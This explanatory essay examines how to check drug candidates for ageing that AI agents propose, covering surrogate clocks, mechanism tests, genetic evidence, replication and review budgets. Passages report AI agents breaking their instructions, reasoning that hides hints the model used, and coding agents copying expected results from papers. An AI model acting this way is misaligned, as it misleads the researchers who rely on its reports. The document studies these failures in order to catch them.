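Two bioinformaticians checked 100 of the agents' analyses against eight criteria. After setting aside problems with the original data, they found 11 errors in 1,499 judgements, an accuracy of 99.3%. In four cases the agent didn't clearly identify the treated and control groups, in four it described a statistical test that the checkers didn't recognise, and in three it compared young animals with old ones, which its instructions forbade. Each analysis has to pass all eight criteria, so the errors could have affected up to 11 of the 100 analyses. The check also covered only whether the agents followed a sound procedure, which can still produce a misleading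 clock score.

Ying and colleagues then compared their high-scoring results with databases of genes and drugs known to affect lifespan. The direction of the effect agreed for 17 of 21 genes and all five drugs. This support is weaker than it seems because the scoring agent added 30 points for treatments that act on established ageing pathways and subtracted 50 for results that contradicted accepted biology. The team had also trained the main clock partly on animals given treatments that change lifespan.

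The team chose ouabain, a heart drug that also kills worn-out cells, for a test in live animals. The agents' evidence came from a 2019 experiment on old female mice, with six in each group. The paper's introduction describes ouabain as not previously studied for anti-ageing effects, but the agents had rediscovered a promising drug. *Senotherapy for chronic lung disease* cites earlier work in which ouabain reduced frailty in ageing mice.

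In the new experiment, 20-month-old male mice received injections of ouabain or salt solution for three months. Frailty increased in the mice given salt solution but not in those given ouabain, with 15 or 16 mice in each group. The treated mice's hearts also pumped more blood, and immune cells in one of two brain regions looked less inflamed, but those tests used only four or five mice per group. Ouabain belongs to a class of drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, so the heart result is weak evidence of an effect on ageing. People judge much of the frailty score by eye, from signs such as coat condition and tremor, and the paper's methods describe randomisation but not blinding. The team didn't measure lifespan.

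The frailty result is still better evidence than another clock reading, because the agents hadn't searched for it. But it concerns one drug that already had support, so we can infer very little from it about how many of the other 500 would work.

### Checking the winner

A record of every candidate tried lets readers judge how impressive the best score is. Among 1,000 useless pills tested with a measurement error of 1, the highest score would be about 3.2 by chance. A single useless pill chosen in advance would score that high only about once in 1,500 tests. But the record will be incomplete if the AI discarded candidates before anyone logged them, and even a complete record can't show whether the best candidate scored well because of a flaw in the measurement.

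Withholding some measurements from the search removes much of the luck from the result. If researchers measure the winning pill again in new animals, its score should average 2.3, because the lucky error is unlikely to recur. A drug that changes the cell mix would still pass this check if researchers used the same clock, so they should also withhold a different kind of measurement, such as frailty. Withheld data also lose value with repeated use. If a team checks 20 equally good pills and keeps the best, that pill's new score will overstate its true effect by about 1.9.

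Shrinking the estimates with Gao and colleagues' formula corrects for ordinary luck but not for rare, large flaws. Suppose one pill in 1,000 has a flaw that adds 10 points to its score. This raises the variance of the scores only from 2.0 to 2.1, so the formula still roughly halves every score. A search of 1,000 pills has a 63% chance of including at least one flawed pill, which will almost certainly have the highest score, at about 10. The formula then gives an estimated true effect of about 5, although the average true effect of flawed pills is zero. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true effects, the highest-scoring candidates can even get worse as their scores rise.

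Researchers can check whether the ranking predicts test results by testing a random sample of lower-ranked candidates alongside the top-ranked ones. Chemists did something similar with 549 molecules ranked high, middle and low in a docking search against a dopamine receptor. About 24% of the top-scoring molecules bound to the receptor, and none of the lowest-scoring ones did. In simulations of very large searches, spreading 100 tests across the top million molecules instead of the top 100 cut the share of tested molecules that were flawed from 100% to between 25% and 50%. But if a flaw affects one pill in 1,000, a random sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including a flawed pill. And if the follow-up test is itself a surrogate, researchers still can't tell from the sample whether the ranking predicts the final outcome.

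Combining several measures helps most when they fail for different reasons. Two blood clocks may both respond to the mix of cells in the blood, while a clock, a walking test and a kidney test are less likely to share a flaw. *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation in some situations but not all. If the AI can see every measure, it may find a drug that improves them all without improving health, so researchers should keep at least one out of the search. Even then, a three-month study with excellent results on every measure could miss a cancer that takes years to appear.

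## Checking the mechanism

A pill that changes the mix of cells in the blood can lower an ageing clock's reading as much as one that slows ageing. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out how each pill works. They change one step in the proposed causal chain and check whether the next step responds, which a correlation between the two can't show.

An untested explanation adds very little support to a claim, because a language model can argue convincingly for opposite conclusions. For example, it can argue that blocking an inflammatory protein should slow ageing because inflammation damages tissue, or that blocking the same protein should make ageing worse because inflammation helps the body fight infections and clear away damaged cells.

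Explaining a claim can also make people less willing to give it up when the evidence for it is discredited. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people invented case histories suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. Those who wrote an explanation of the link tended to keep believing in it even after the researchers admitted inventing the cases. A reviewer can ask the AI, in a separate session, to explain why the pill would do harm. If that explanation is just as convincing, neither one should count as evidence.

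### Does the drug work through its target?

Researchers should start by checking that the drug binds its target in living tissue at the dose people will take. They can measure the target's activity in a biopsy, or inject a radioactive tracer that binds the same target and see on a scan how much of the tracer the drug displaces.

The cancer drug iniparib shows what can happen without this check. Its developers believed it blocked PARP, a protein that helps cells repair their DNA. In a trial of 123 women with a hard-to-treat breast cancer, typical survival was 12.3 months with iniparib and 7.7 months without it. A trial of 519 women failed to confirm the benefit, and laboratory studies found that iniparib barely blocked PARP in cells. The failure was therefore not evidence against targeting PARP, and drugs that do block it now treat several cancers.

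The effect should also rise with the dose, and then level off as the drug fills its target. For simple binding, the formula is:

share of target occupied = C ÷ (C + K)

K is the concentration at which the drug occupies half of its target protein. The drug occupies 90% of the target at 9 times K and 99% at 90 times K. If inflammation keeps falling steeply between those two concentrations, the drug may be acting on something else as well. The steep fall could also occur if the target protein is so active that the last tenth of it is enough to cause inflammation.

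A stricter check is to remove the drug's target and see whether the drug still works. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) used gene editing to delete the supposed targets of several cancer drugs that were already in clinical trials. The drugs killed cancer cells that lacked the targets just as well. One of them, OTS964, worked by blocking a different protein, CDK11. If the anti-inflammatory pill works through its proposed target, it should do nothing for mice that lack that protein, although mice without it from birth may have adapted to its absence.

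Researchers can then try a second, chemically unrelated molecule that blocks the same target, because two very different molecules are unlikely to share side effects. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure but other CETP blockers didn't, which suggested that the rise came from torcetrapib itself and not from blocking CETP. For the pill, the second molecule could be an antibody against the same protein.

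A correct explanation should also predict something people wouldn't otherwise expect. Everolimus suppresses the immune system in transplant patients by blocking mTORC1, which triggers cell growth. Some researchers suspected that older people have weaker immunity because their mTORC1 is overactive, so they predicted that a low dose of everolimus would strengthen their immune response. Mannick and colleagues (2014) gave 218 older volunteers everolimus or a placebo for six weeks, then a flu vaccine. Everolimus improved the response to the vaccine by about 20%.

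If a result like that has a 60% chance of occurring when the explanation is right and a 10% chance when it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 6. Observing the result would then raise the probability that the explanation is right from, for example, 10% to 40%. But even a successful surprising prediction doesn't guarantee the final outcome. A related drug later failed to reduce respiratory illness in a trial of about 1,000 older people.

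### Inherited variants as natural experiments

A drug can pass all these checks and still have the wrong target. If inflammation doesn't drive ageing, blocking it perfectly won't help. Mendelian randomisation tests this link by using inherited differences in genes as natural experiments. Each parent has two copies of most genes and passes one on at random, which is much like tossing a coin to decide who gets a drug. With LDL cholesterol, the method works like this:

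1. Find a genetic variant that changes the thing of interest. Suppose one lowers LDL by 0.4 mmol/L.
2. Check that people with and without the variant are otherwise similar, for example in ancestry.
3. Compare how often they get the disease. Suppose the odds of heart disease are 0.73 times as high in people with the variant.
4. Scale the result to a standard change in LDL. Here ln(0.73) ÷ 0.4 = −0.79 for each mmol/L, and e^−0.79 is about 0.45. A lifelong reduction of 1 mmol/L would therefore cut the odds by about 55%.
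5. Repeat this with variants in other genes. If LDL causes the disease, variants that lower it in different ways should give similar answers.

The invented numbers are close to the real result. Ference and colleagues (2012) combined data on nine variants in six genes from more than 312,000 people and found that each 1 mmol/L of lifelong LDL reduction lowered the risk of heart disease by about 54%. The variants gave very similar estimates.

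Voight and colleagues (2012) applied the method to both LDL and HDL. The table shows how the odds of a heart attack change when each kind of cholesterol rises by one standard deviation.

| | Ordinary observational studies | Inherited variants | Drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDL | 54% higher | 113% higher | Lowering LDL prevents heart attacks |
| HDL | 38% lower | 7% lower (from 32% lower to 26% higher) | Raising HDL has added no clear benefit |

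The range for HDL is wide, but a single genetic variant gave a clearer result. The variant raises HDL without much effect on other blood fats, and observational studies implied that people with it should have 13% fewer heart attacks. In a comparison of 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who hadn't, the variant made almost no difference to the risk. These results were published in 2012, before the large evacetrapib trial enrolled its patients.

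### When inherited variants mislead

Mendelian randomisation depends on three assumptions. The genetic variant must change the suspected cause. No other factor, such as ancestry, may influence both who has the variant and who gets the disease. And the variant must affect the disease only through the suspected cause.

The third assumption is the hardest to check because many genes do several jobs. OpenGWAS's *About the Genotype-Phenotype Map (GPMap)* distinguishes vertical from horizontal pleiotropy. The method relies on vertical pleiotropy, in which a variant affects one trait through another, as when it lowers LDL and so prevents heart attacks. In horizontal pleiotropy, a variant affects the traits separately. If it lowers LDL and also makes blood clot less easily, researchers may credit the lower LDL with a benefit that came from reduced clotting.

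Many genes have several effects. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 genome-wide association studies, which scan many people's DNA for variants linked to a trait, and found that 64% of the genes implicated were linked to traits across several diseases. Genes with the most links, often involved in immunity and inflammation, were also more common among the targets of drug programmes that companies had stopped for safety reasons. The anti-inflammatory pill may well have a target of this kind.

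Age also complicates the comparison, because a genetic variant acts from conception, while a patient may start a drug at 70. In trials, statins reduced vascular events by 23% for each 1 mmol/L drop in LDL, whereas Ference and colleagues found a 54% reduction in heart disease for the same drop over a lifetime. On the logarithmic scale used in step 4, the lifelong effect is about three times as large. Starting late may also explain why lowering Lp(a) didn't help people who already had heart disease.

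For ageing, the effect could even reverse as people get older. Having less of an inflammatory protein might protect arteries at 40 but leave people vulnerable to pneumonia at 80, and a variant that lowers the protein for life shows only the combined result. Studies that recruit older people also leave out those who died young, which can hide a variant's early harm. Variants also can't reveal side effects caused by the drug molecule itself.

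### How much genetic support helps

Drugs whose targets have genetic support are more likely to reach the market. Minikel, Painter and colleagues examined 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024). They counted a pair as supported if human genetics linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. Among pairs that entered human trials, those with support were 2.6 times as likely to lead to an approved drug as those without. The figure was 3.7 when the evidence came from a catalogue of inherited diseases, which usually have a single, well-established gene.

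Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, repeated the analysis in October with new software and got 2.63. Replacing the genetic data with newer public data hardly changed the result, but replacing the trial data with a pool of public sources cut it to about 1.5. Part of that fall occurred because the approval rate was 36% in the pooled data instead of 14%, and a higher overall rate limits how many times better one group can do than another. A single, carefully curated public source gave 2.92, so the higher estimates are probably closer to the truth.

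If one drug in ten succeeds and few have genetic support, a ratio of 2.6 implies about a 23% chance for a supported drug and 9% for an unsupported one. A lack of genetic support is therefore only weak evidence against a drug. *Human genetic evidence is associated with drug approval across therapeutic areas* (Paterson, 2026) found a similar gap, with 13.6% of supported pairs approved and 4.6% of the rest. But it also found that genetic evidence alone was of little use for picking successful drugs.

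The estimates are rougher than they look. The Codon's *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* found some strange matches in Minikel and colleagues' data. The matching rules treated melanoma and a tumour of the adrenal gland as similar enough to share genetic evidence, but not a heart attack and acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. PCSK9, one of the best examples of a drug target found through genetics, therefore counted as unsupported for that syndrome.

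The analysis also didn't account for the direction of the effect. If people with a broken gene are more likely to get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein will probably make the disease worse, but the analysis still counted that drug and disease as a supported pair. A reviewer of a single drug can check the direction and should give the drug no credit for genetic support if the evidence suggests it would make the disease worse.

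Most of the genetic support also came to light after companies had started work on the drugs, so the success rate may be much lower for an AI that searches all known genetic links for new targets. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that approved drugs targeted four of 19 genes known from single-gene forms of the disease, and two of 645 genes newly linked to it by large association studies. Drug companies have had little time to act on the newer links, but many of those links may also be to the wrong gene. A variant often lies between genes, and *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* found that two newer methods for identifying the gene it affects were no better at predicting approved targets than choosing the nearest gene.

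### Do causal claims need a mechanism?

Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much evidence of a mechanism should count. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a causal claim normally takes both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the outcome, usually a correlation, and evidence of a mechanism that could produce that difference. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other, since a hidden common cause may produce a correlation, and a second mechanism may cancel out the effect of a real one.

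Supporters of this view point to Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 had doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths fell sharply, but many doctors rejected the finding, partly because nobody knew about germs and his explanation seemed implausible. Critics argue that the fall in deaths was good evidence by itself, and that patients died because doctors waited for a mechanism. Doctors also used aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone knew how it worked.

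Jeremy Howick, in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (2011), stresses how often reasoning from mechanisms has misled doctors. One example was the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts so they wouldn't choke on vomit. Gilbert and colleagues (2005) found that by 1970 studies already linked the position to cot death, and that acting on them might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK alone. Howick still accepts mechanistic reasoning if it covers every link from treatment to outcome and allows for other effects of the treatment.

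The heart rhythm drugs tested in CAST did suppress extra heartbeats, but they still caused deaths. They are a harder case for Russo and Williamson than the choking theory, which defenders can dismiss as a story without the evidence that Russo and Williamson ask for. Howick's warning therefore matters most when someone wants to approve a drug based on its mechanism. A failed mechanistic check is more informative than a passed one, because one wrong step can refute the explanation, but a drug may cause a harm that nobody has looked for even if every step is right.

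### The FDA's plausible mechanism framework

For some rare diseases, the FDA is willing to give mechanism much more weight. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug designed for his own mutation. The mutation disabled a liver enzyme that helps remove ammonia, which is poisonous. Nobody could run a randomised trial of a drug made for one child. A liver biopsy was too risky, so his doctors judged the treatment partly by the fact that he could eat more protein with less medicine.

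In February, the FDA issued a draft on how companies might win approval for such treatments, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). Officials had earlier called the framework a pathway, but Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) points out that the draft creates no new pathway and leaves the legal standard unchanged. Companies still need a well-controlled study, though it may be very small and compare patients with records of how the untreated disease progresses. The table applies the framework's five elements to a single-gene disease and to the anti-inflammatory pill.

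| What the FDA looks for | Disease caused by one known mutation | The anti-inflammatory pill |
|---|---|---|
| A specific abnormality that causes the disease | A DNA test finds it | Ageing has many causes, and this protein's share is unknown |
| A treatment aimed at that cause | The drug corrects the mutation or makes up for it | The pill acts on one possible cause |
| A well-understood course without treatment | Patients often decline early and in similar ways | One healthy 65-year-old may live five years and another thirty |
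| Confirmation that the drug hit its target | Edited DNA or a working enzyme | Lower activity of the protein, which is easy to measure |
| Better health or a better course of disease | Sometimes obvious within months | A difference of a few percentage points after years |

The pill could soon satisfy only the fourth element. Officials say treatments for common diseases might also use the framework, but slightly slower ageing is harder to recognise without a control group than a large improvement in a disease that never improves by itself. Even some rare diseases may not fit. According to Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*, patient groups want the FDA to make clear that drugs that only slow a disease can qualify.

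On 27 October 2026 the FDA published a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*. MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing* explains that a single licence could cover several versions of a treatment, each for a different mutation in the same gene. A company would define in advance which parts may change, such as the strand of RNA that guides the editor to the mutation. It could then add versions without a new trial, using laboratory tests and existing patient data, but would have to check each one for unintended edits. The draft isn't binding, and MichBio notes that the draft doesn't establish that laboratory results predict how patients will do.

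Mechanism is also becoming more important in the approval of ordinary drugs. In February 2026, senior FDA officials Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad announced that the agency would normally ask for one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials. A June draft guidance allows the confirmatory evidence to include information about mechanism, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). But Makary and Prasad said the FDA might still want two trials for a drug that has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific" mechanism or was tested on a surrogate endpoint, and a pill for ageing could easily meet both descriptions.

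### Looking inside the AI model

Reviewers could also try to find out how the AI reached its conclusion. Asking the AI isn't reliable. Researchers at Anthropic (2025) put hints in test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Interpretability researchers examine the model's internal calculations and change them to see how the output changes, much as biologists delete a gene to learn what it does.

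In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and Prima Mente, which builds AI models for brain disease, described examining Pleiades, a Prima Mente model that could help distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it. Pleiades analyses fragments of DNA that cells release into the blood. The researchers found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which people hadn't used as a marker of Alzheimer's before. They then built a simpler test from that finding, and it also worked on a separate group of patients.

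The finding made the model's prediction much easier to check. Cells cut up their DNA in different ways as they die, so fragment lengths might carry information about dying brain cells. But lengths also depend on how soon the blood is processed, because white blood cells in a tube left too long burst and release long pieces of DNA. If a clinic processed its Alzheimer's samples more slowly than its other samples, the lengths could differ for reasons unrelated to the disease, as probably happened with OvaCheck. Researchers can test for this in a few days by splitting each person's blood between several tubes, processing them after different delays and seeing whether the prediction changes.

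Interpretability can reveal which pattern a model uses, but only experiments on people, animals or cells can show whether that pattern reflects a cause of disease. Interpretability is also more useful for a model that predicts from measurements, which researchers can repeat, than for a chatbot that proposes a drug after reading thousands of papers.

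## Repeating the work independently

Every check of a mechanism is an experiment that can go wrong. Someone might mislabel a tube, or the ten treated mice might happen to be unusually healthy. Repeating the work can catch such errors, but the four ways to repeat it catch different ones.

| Kind of repetition | Example for the anti-inflammatory pill | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same analysis on the same data | Run the team's own code on its blood measurements | Coding mistakes, missing data, invented numbers |
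| Analyse the same data differently | Ask five statisticians to choose how to treat dropouts and odd readings | A result that depends on one arbitrary choice |
| Repeat the experiment elsewhere | Have another laboratory give the pill to new mice of the same strain | Luck, or a quirk of the first laboratory |
| Test the idea in another species or system | Try the pill in other strains of mice, then in people | An effect that occurs only in the first kind of animal |

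In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues call the first three kinds reproducibility, robustness and replicability. Leeman's team tested robustness when it reanalysed A-Lab's X-ray data.

A large project called SCORE tested published research in the social and behavioural sciences in three ways. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results. Rerunning the original analysis gave at least roughly the same result for 74% of 143 papers. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts each reanalysed the data in their own way, and 74% of them reached the original conclusion. New data supported the original result for only 49% of 164 papers. The different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a claim that passes an easy test may still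 fail a more demanding one.

Small samples don't explain most of the failures to replicate results with new data. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the typical repeat had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but the typical effect in the repeats was less than half that size.

### The cancer biology project

In 2013 the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Other scientists reviewed each plan before the work began, to keep the team from changing the analysis to suit the result. By 2020 the team had completed only 50 experiments, from 23 papers.

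Errington and colleagues report that none of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it. The team had to ask the original authors for the missing details, but got no reply or no help for 32% of the experiments. Once laboratory work started, two-thirds of the plans needed changes, and the team could make only 41% of those changes.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that, across the 50 experiments, the median effect for positive results was 85% smaller than in the original papers, at 0.43 standard deviations instead of 2.96. Only 43% of the repeated effects were statistically significant in the original direction, compared with about 87% expected if the original estimates had been right.

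The selection effect probably explains part of the fall. Journals prefer striking results, and the project chose papers that had attracted attention. Poor experimental design may explain some of the rest, since none of the original animal experiments reported blinding and only one reported randomisation. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was wrong, because a small difference between the laboratories may have changed the result.

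When effects shrink this much, a repeat planned around the original effect size can be far too small. Three or four animals per group are usually enough to detect an effect of 2.96 standard deviations, but an effect of 0.43 needs about 85 per group. The original results were still somewhat informative, because larger effects tended to stay larger when the team repeated them (a correlation of 0.47).

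### Testing drugs on mice at three sites

The US Interventions Testing Program runs its first test of each compound in parallel at three sites: the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, the University of Michigan and the University of Texas in San Antonio. Each site gives the compound to mice and records how long they live. The sites use the same diet, breeding and monitoring. Austad and colleagues note that the programme uses enough mice to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, even if one site produces no data that year. The programme also publishes its results when a compound fails to extend lifespan.

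Most laboratories use inbred mice, which are almost genetically identical within a strain. If a strain is prone to a particular tumour, a drug that slows the tumour may appear to slow ageing. The programme instead crosses four inbred strains over two generations, so each mouse has its own mix of genes.

Its best-known success is rapamycin, which lengthened life in both sexes. UT San Antonio reports a gain of up to 28% and says treatment worked even when it began in middle age or later. Acarbose, a diabetes drug that slows the digestion of starch, also passed. *Acarbose, 17-α-estradiol, and nordihydroguaiaretic acid extend mouse lifespan preferentially in males* reports that it lengthened typical lifespan by 22% in males and 5% in females.

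Resveratrol, a compound in red wine, became famous in 2006, when an experiment found that it helped overweight mice on a fatty diet live longer. The programme gave it to mice on an ordinary diet and found no clear effect on lifespan. Both results may be right, since resveratrol might protect mice from the effects of a bad diet without slowing ageing.

*Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* reports that about 25% of 62 drugs tested had a positive effect, mostly in males. According to *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril*, reviewers had already selected these drugs from the proposals for the strength of their evidence. One in four is therefore a high estimate of the chance that an AI's untested suggestion would work, and it applies only to mice.

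Having three sites also helps when one of them gets odd results. In a study published in June 2026, untreated females at the Jackson Laboratory lived unusually long, which would make any drug look worse by comparison. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the other two sites, only the diabetes drugs mitoglitazone and pioglitazone still seemed harmful. Dropping a site after seeing its data is risky, because researchers could use the same excuse to remove results they dislike. But with a single site, the team might never have noticed the problem. Mitoglitazone had lengthened males' lives in an earlier round, according to *Interventions Testing Program Finds Three New Compounds*, so a drug's effect may depend on the dose, the animal's sex and the age at which treatment starts.

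### An audit of KOSMOS

KOSMOS is an AI system that reads papers, analyses data and proposes discoveries by itself. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) checked three of its hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. The study rebuilt each analysis and reran it with thousands of randomly chosen genes in place of the ones KOSMOS had picked. If random genes predict the response equally well, there is no reason to think KOSMOS's genes are special.

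| KOSMOS's hypothesis | Result | Random genes that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-damage genes respond more strongly through p53, a protein that helps to prevent cancer | Correlation of −0.40 in four cell lines | 76% | False |
| The gene OGT predicts which genes radiation turns down in breast cancer cells | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34% | Not supported |
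| The gene CDO1 predicts which genes radiation turns up in the same cells | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% | Well supported |
| Twelve genes predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | C-index of 0.613 in 248 patients | 1.7% | Uncertain |

OGT and CDO1 were two parts of one hypothesis. The prostate result is uncertain because 37% of random 12-gene sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients as strongly, measured by the hazard ratio.

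Two of these verdicts are overstated. With only four cell lines, even a perfect correlation would arise by chance about one time in 12, so the first test could never have given convincing support. It shows that KOSMOS had no good evidence for the claim, but the claim could still be true. The second verdict concerns CDO1. Since 0.39% of 10,000 genes is 39 genes, luck alone would produce a correlation that strong if KOSMOS found CDO1 by searching through thousands of genes.

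The audit also reanalyzed the same data KOSMOS had used, as Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge. Finding out whether the CDO1 result was luck requires data from new cell lines or new patients.

### What Co-Scientist's "confirmed" suggestions were

In 2026, reports circulated that laboratory tests had confirmed two of more than 20 ideas about ageing from Co-Scientist, Google's AI system for generating hypotheses. The original source, Google DeepMind's *Fast-tracking genetic leads to reverse cellular aging*, describes how the biologists Omar Abudayyeh and Jonathan Gootenberg asked Co-Scientist to search the literature for genetic factors that might reverse ageing. Their laboratory then validated "a couple" of its suggestions, which made cells younger and improved their function. The figure of two appears in a secondary account, The Context's *Co-Scientist moved the bottleneck in aging research, it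 didn't remove it*.

"Confirmed" therefore meant the laboratory that asked for the ideas saw the change it hoped for in cells. Google DeepMind doesn't name the genes, define "younger" or say how large the effects were, so nobody else can repeat the tests. It also doesn't say how many suggestions the laboratory tried. If it tried 20 and two worked, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 32%. To find out whether Co-Scientist helped, the laboratory could test the suggested genes alongside 20 picked by experts and 20 picked at random, without telling the people who examine the cells how each gene was chosen.

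### AI agents that repeat published studies

Checking published work takes a lot of labour. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) cites a project in which 347 social scientists reproduced 110 papers. AI agents can now do much of this work, although in 2025 the best agent on that benchmark correctly judged the reproducibility of only 37% of papers.

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 specific results. Claude Code got 93% right and Codex 62%. Codex often failed because it couldn't get old code to run. The researchers had already confirmed that nearly all the results could be reproduced, so archives that haven't been checked this way would be harder.

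The other ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised all ten as impossible when they had only the files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents sometimes copied the expected number from the paper. The researchers then told the agents to prefer analyses that matched the paper. Codex fell further, to 60%, while Claude Code scored 70%, so seeing the paper was enough to lower Claude Code's accuracy. Ten tasks is a small sample, but these drops are a reason to hide a result from any agent used to check it.

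In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) hid the results and original code of 48 papers from their agents, which had to rebuild the analyses from the data and a description of the methods. The best agent got the direction of 91% of the estimates right, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its estimates fell within the original margin of error.

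Many of the mistakes came from vague papers. One paper didn't explain which code in the data stood for Democrats, and an agent guessed wrong. The agents were also inconsistent. When Kohler and colleagues ran two agents again on the same papers, the results differed between runs by more than the original margin of error in a quarter to a third of comparisons.

### When two AI systems agree

Suppose half of the analyses that reach a reviewer contain a serious error. An AI checker approves 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the chance that an analysis is sound from 50% to 82%. If a second AI is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, its approval raises the chance to 95%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 82%.

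AI systems that learned from the same text are likely to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an error that models could share in research. An agent told to look up the newest version of a piece of software skipped the search and installed a familiar old one. Another model with the same tendency would repeat the error and appear to confirm the result. A debate between the two models wouldn't help if neither could detect the error.

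Reviewers can measure how often two AIs miss the same errors by planting some. They put one error in each of 100 sound analyses, such as swapping the labels of treated and untreated mice. They also mix in unaltered analyses, so that an AI can't score well by objecting to everything. Suppose each AI misses 20 of the planted errors. If their mistakes are independent, both should miss the same error only about four times. If both miss the same 15, the second AI caught only five of the 20 errors the first missed. Suppose also that 82% of the analyses the first AI approved are sound, and that the second AI approves 95% of those sound analyses. Then about 85% of the analyses that both approve are sound, only slightly more than with the first AI alone.

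*Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) used a similar method to test whether AI could repair code, planting realistic errors in studies that had worked. But people can plant only the errors they think of. If researchers all wrongly assume that a protein drives ageing, none of them will know to plant that error.

### When a repeatable result is still wrong

Errington and colleagues point out that a replicable finding can still be invalid, because every repeat may share the same flaw. Any competent hospital could have confirmed that encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats without learning that the drugs killed people. Once two or three good laboratories agree that the anti-inflammatory pill lowers an ageing clock's reading, the next experiment should measure something closer to the final outcome.

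### Spending a fixed budget

UT San Antonio reports that the mouse programme used to receive about four proposals a year and now receives more than 28. Suppose a funder has $1 million and 100 AI proposals for drugs that lengthen life in mice, and ten of the drugs work. A mouse lifespan study costs about $200,000, so the funder could test five proposals. If it chose them at random, it would test 0.5 working drugs on average.

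Starting with cheap tests works better. In this invented example, rerunning and reanalysing the data eliminates half of the false proposals and one of the real ones. Then 80% of the remaining real proposals and 10% of the remaining false ones pass a repeat in a second laboratory, leaving about 12 candidates.

| Step | Proposals tested | Cost of each | Total cost | Real ones among those tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
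| Rerun and reanalyse the data | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 | 10 |
| Repeat in a second laboratory | 54 | $5,000 | $270,000 | 9 |
| Mouse lifespan study | 3 | $200,000 | $600,000 | About 2 |

The funder could ask a panel of scientists to pick three of the last 12. In SCORE, people predicted with 76–78% accuracy which findings would replicate, while none of the three automated methods was consistently effective. The remaining $30,000 would pay for a second laboratory to repeat six proposals chosen at random from those that failed the first step. If two or three of the six succeed, that step is too strict.

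Making each repeat smaller saves money but provides little information. A failed repeat lowers the odds that the claim is true by about 80% if it had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, but by only about 18% if it had a 20% chance. Since effects tend to shrink when studies are repeated, the funder should make each repeat large enough to detect an effect much smaller than the one the AI reported, even if that means testing fewer proposals.

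Sharing a control group saves money without this drawback. Nine separate experiments with 100 treated and 100 untreated mice each would use 1,800 mice. One experiment with nine treated groups of 100 and a shared control group of 300 would use 1,200, and each comparison would be more precise. But an unusual control group would distort all nine comparisons at once, as the long-lived females in Maine could have done, so the funder should split the mice between at least two sites.

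## Adversarial review

Repeating an experiment can't expose a flaw that every laboratory shares, so someone also has to look for flaws. Adversarial review gives this job to people who have access to the evidence, the skill to understand it and a reward for finding flaws.

Ordinary peer review usually doesn't reward reviewers for finding errors, and reviewers often see only the finished paper. Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in a paper and sent it to about 600 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine.

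### Setting up the review

1. Write down the claim, and what would refute it, before the review starts. "The pill lowers this clock by a year within six months in healthy people" can turn out to be false, but "the pill supports healthy ageing" hardly can.
2. Give reviewers the raw data, the code and the failed attempts. A good result on one clock means much less if the AI tried 40.
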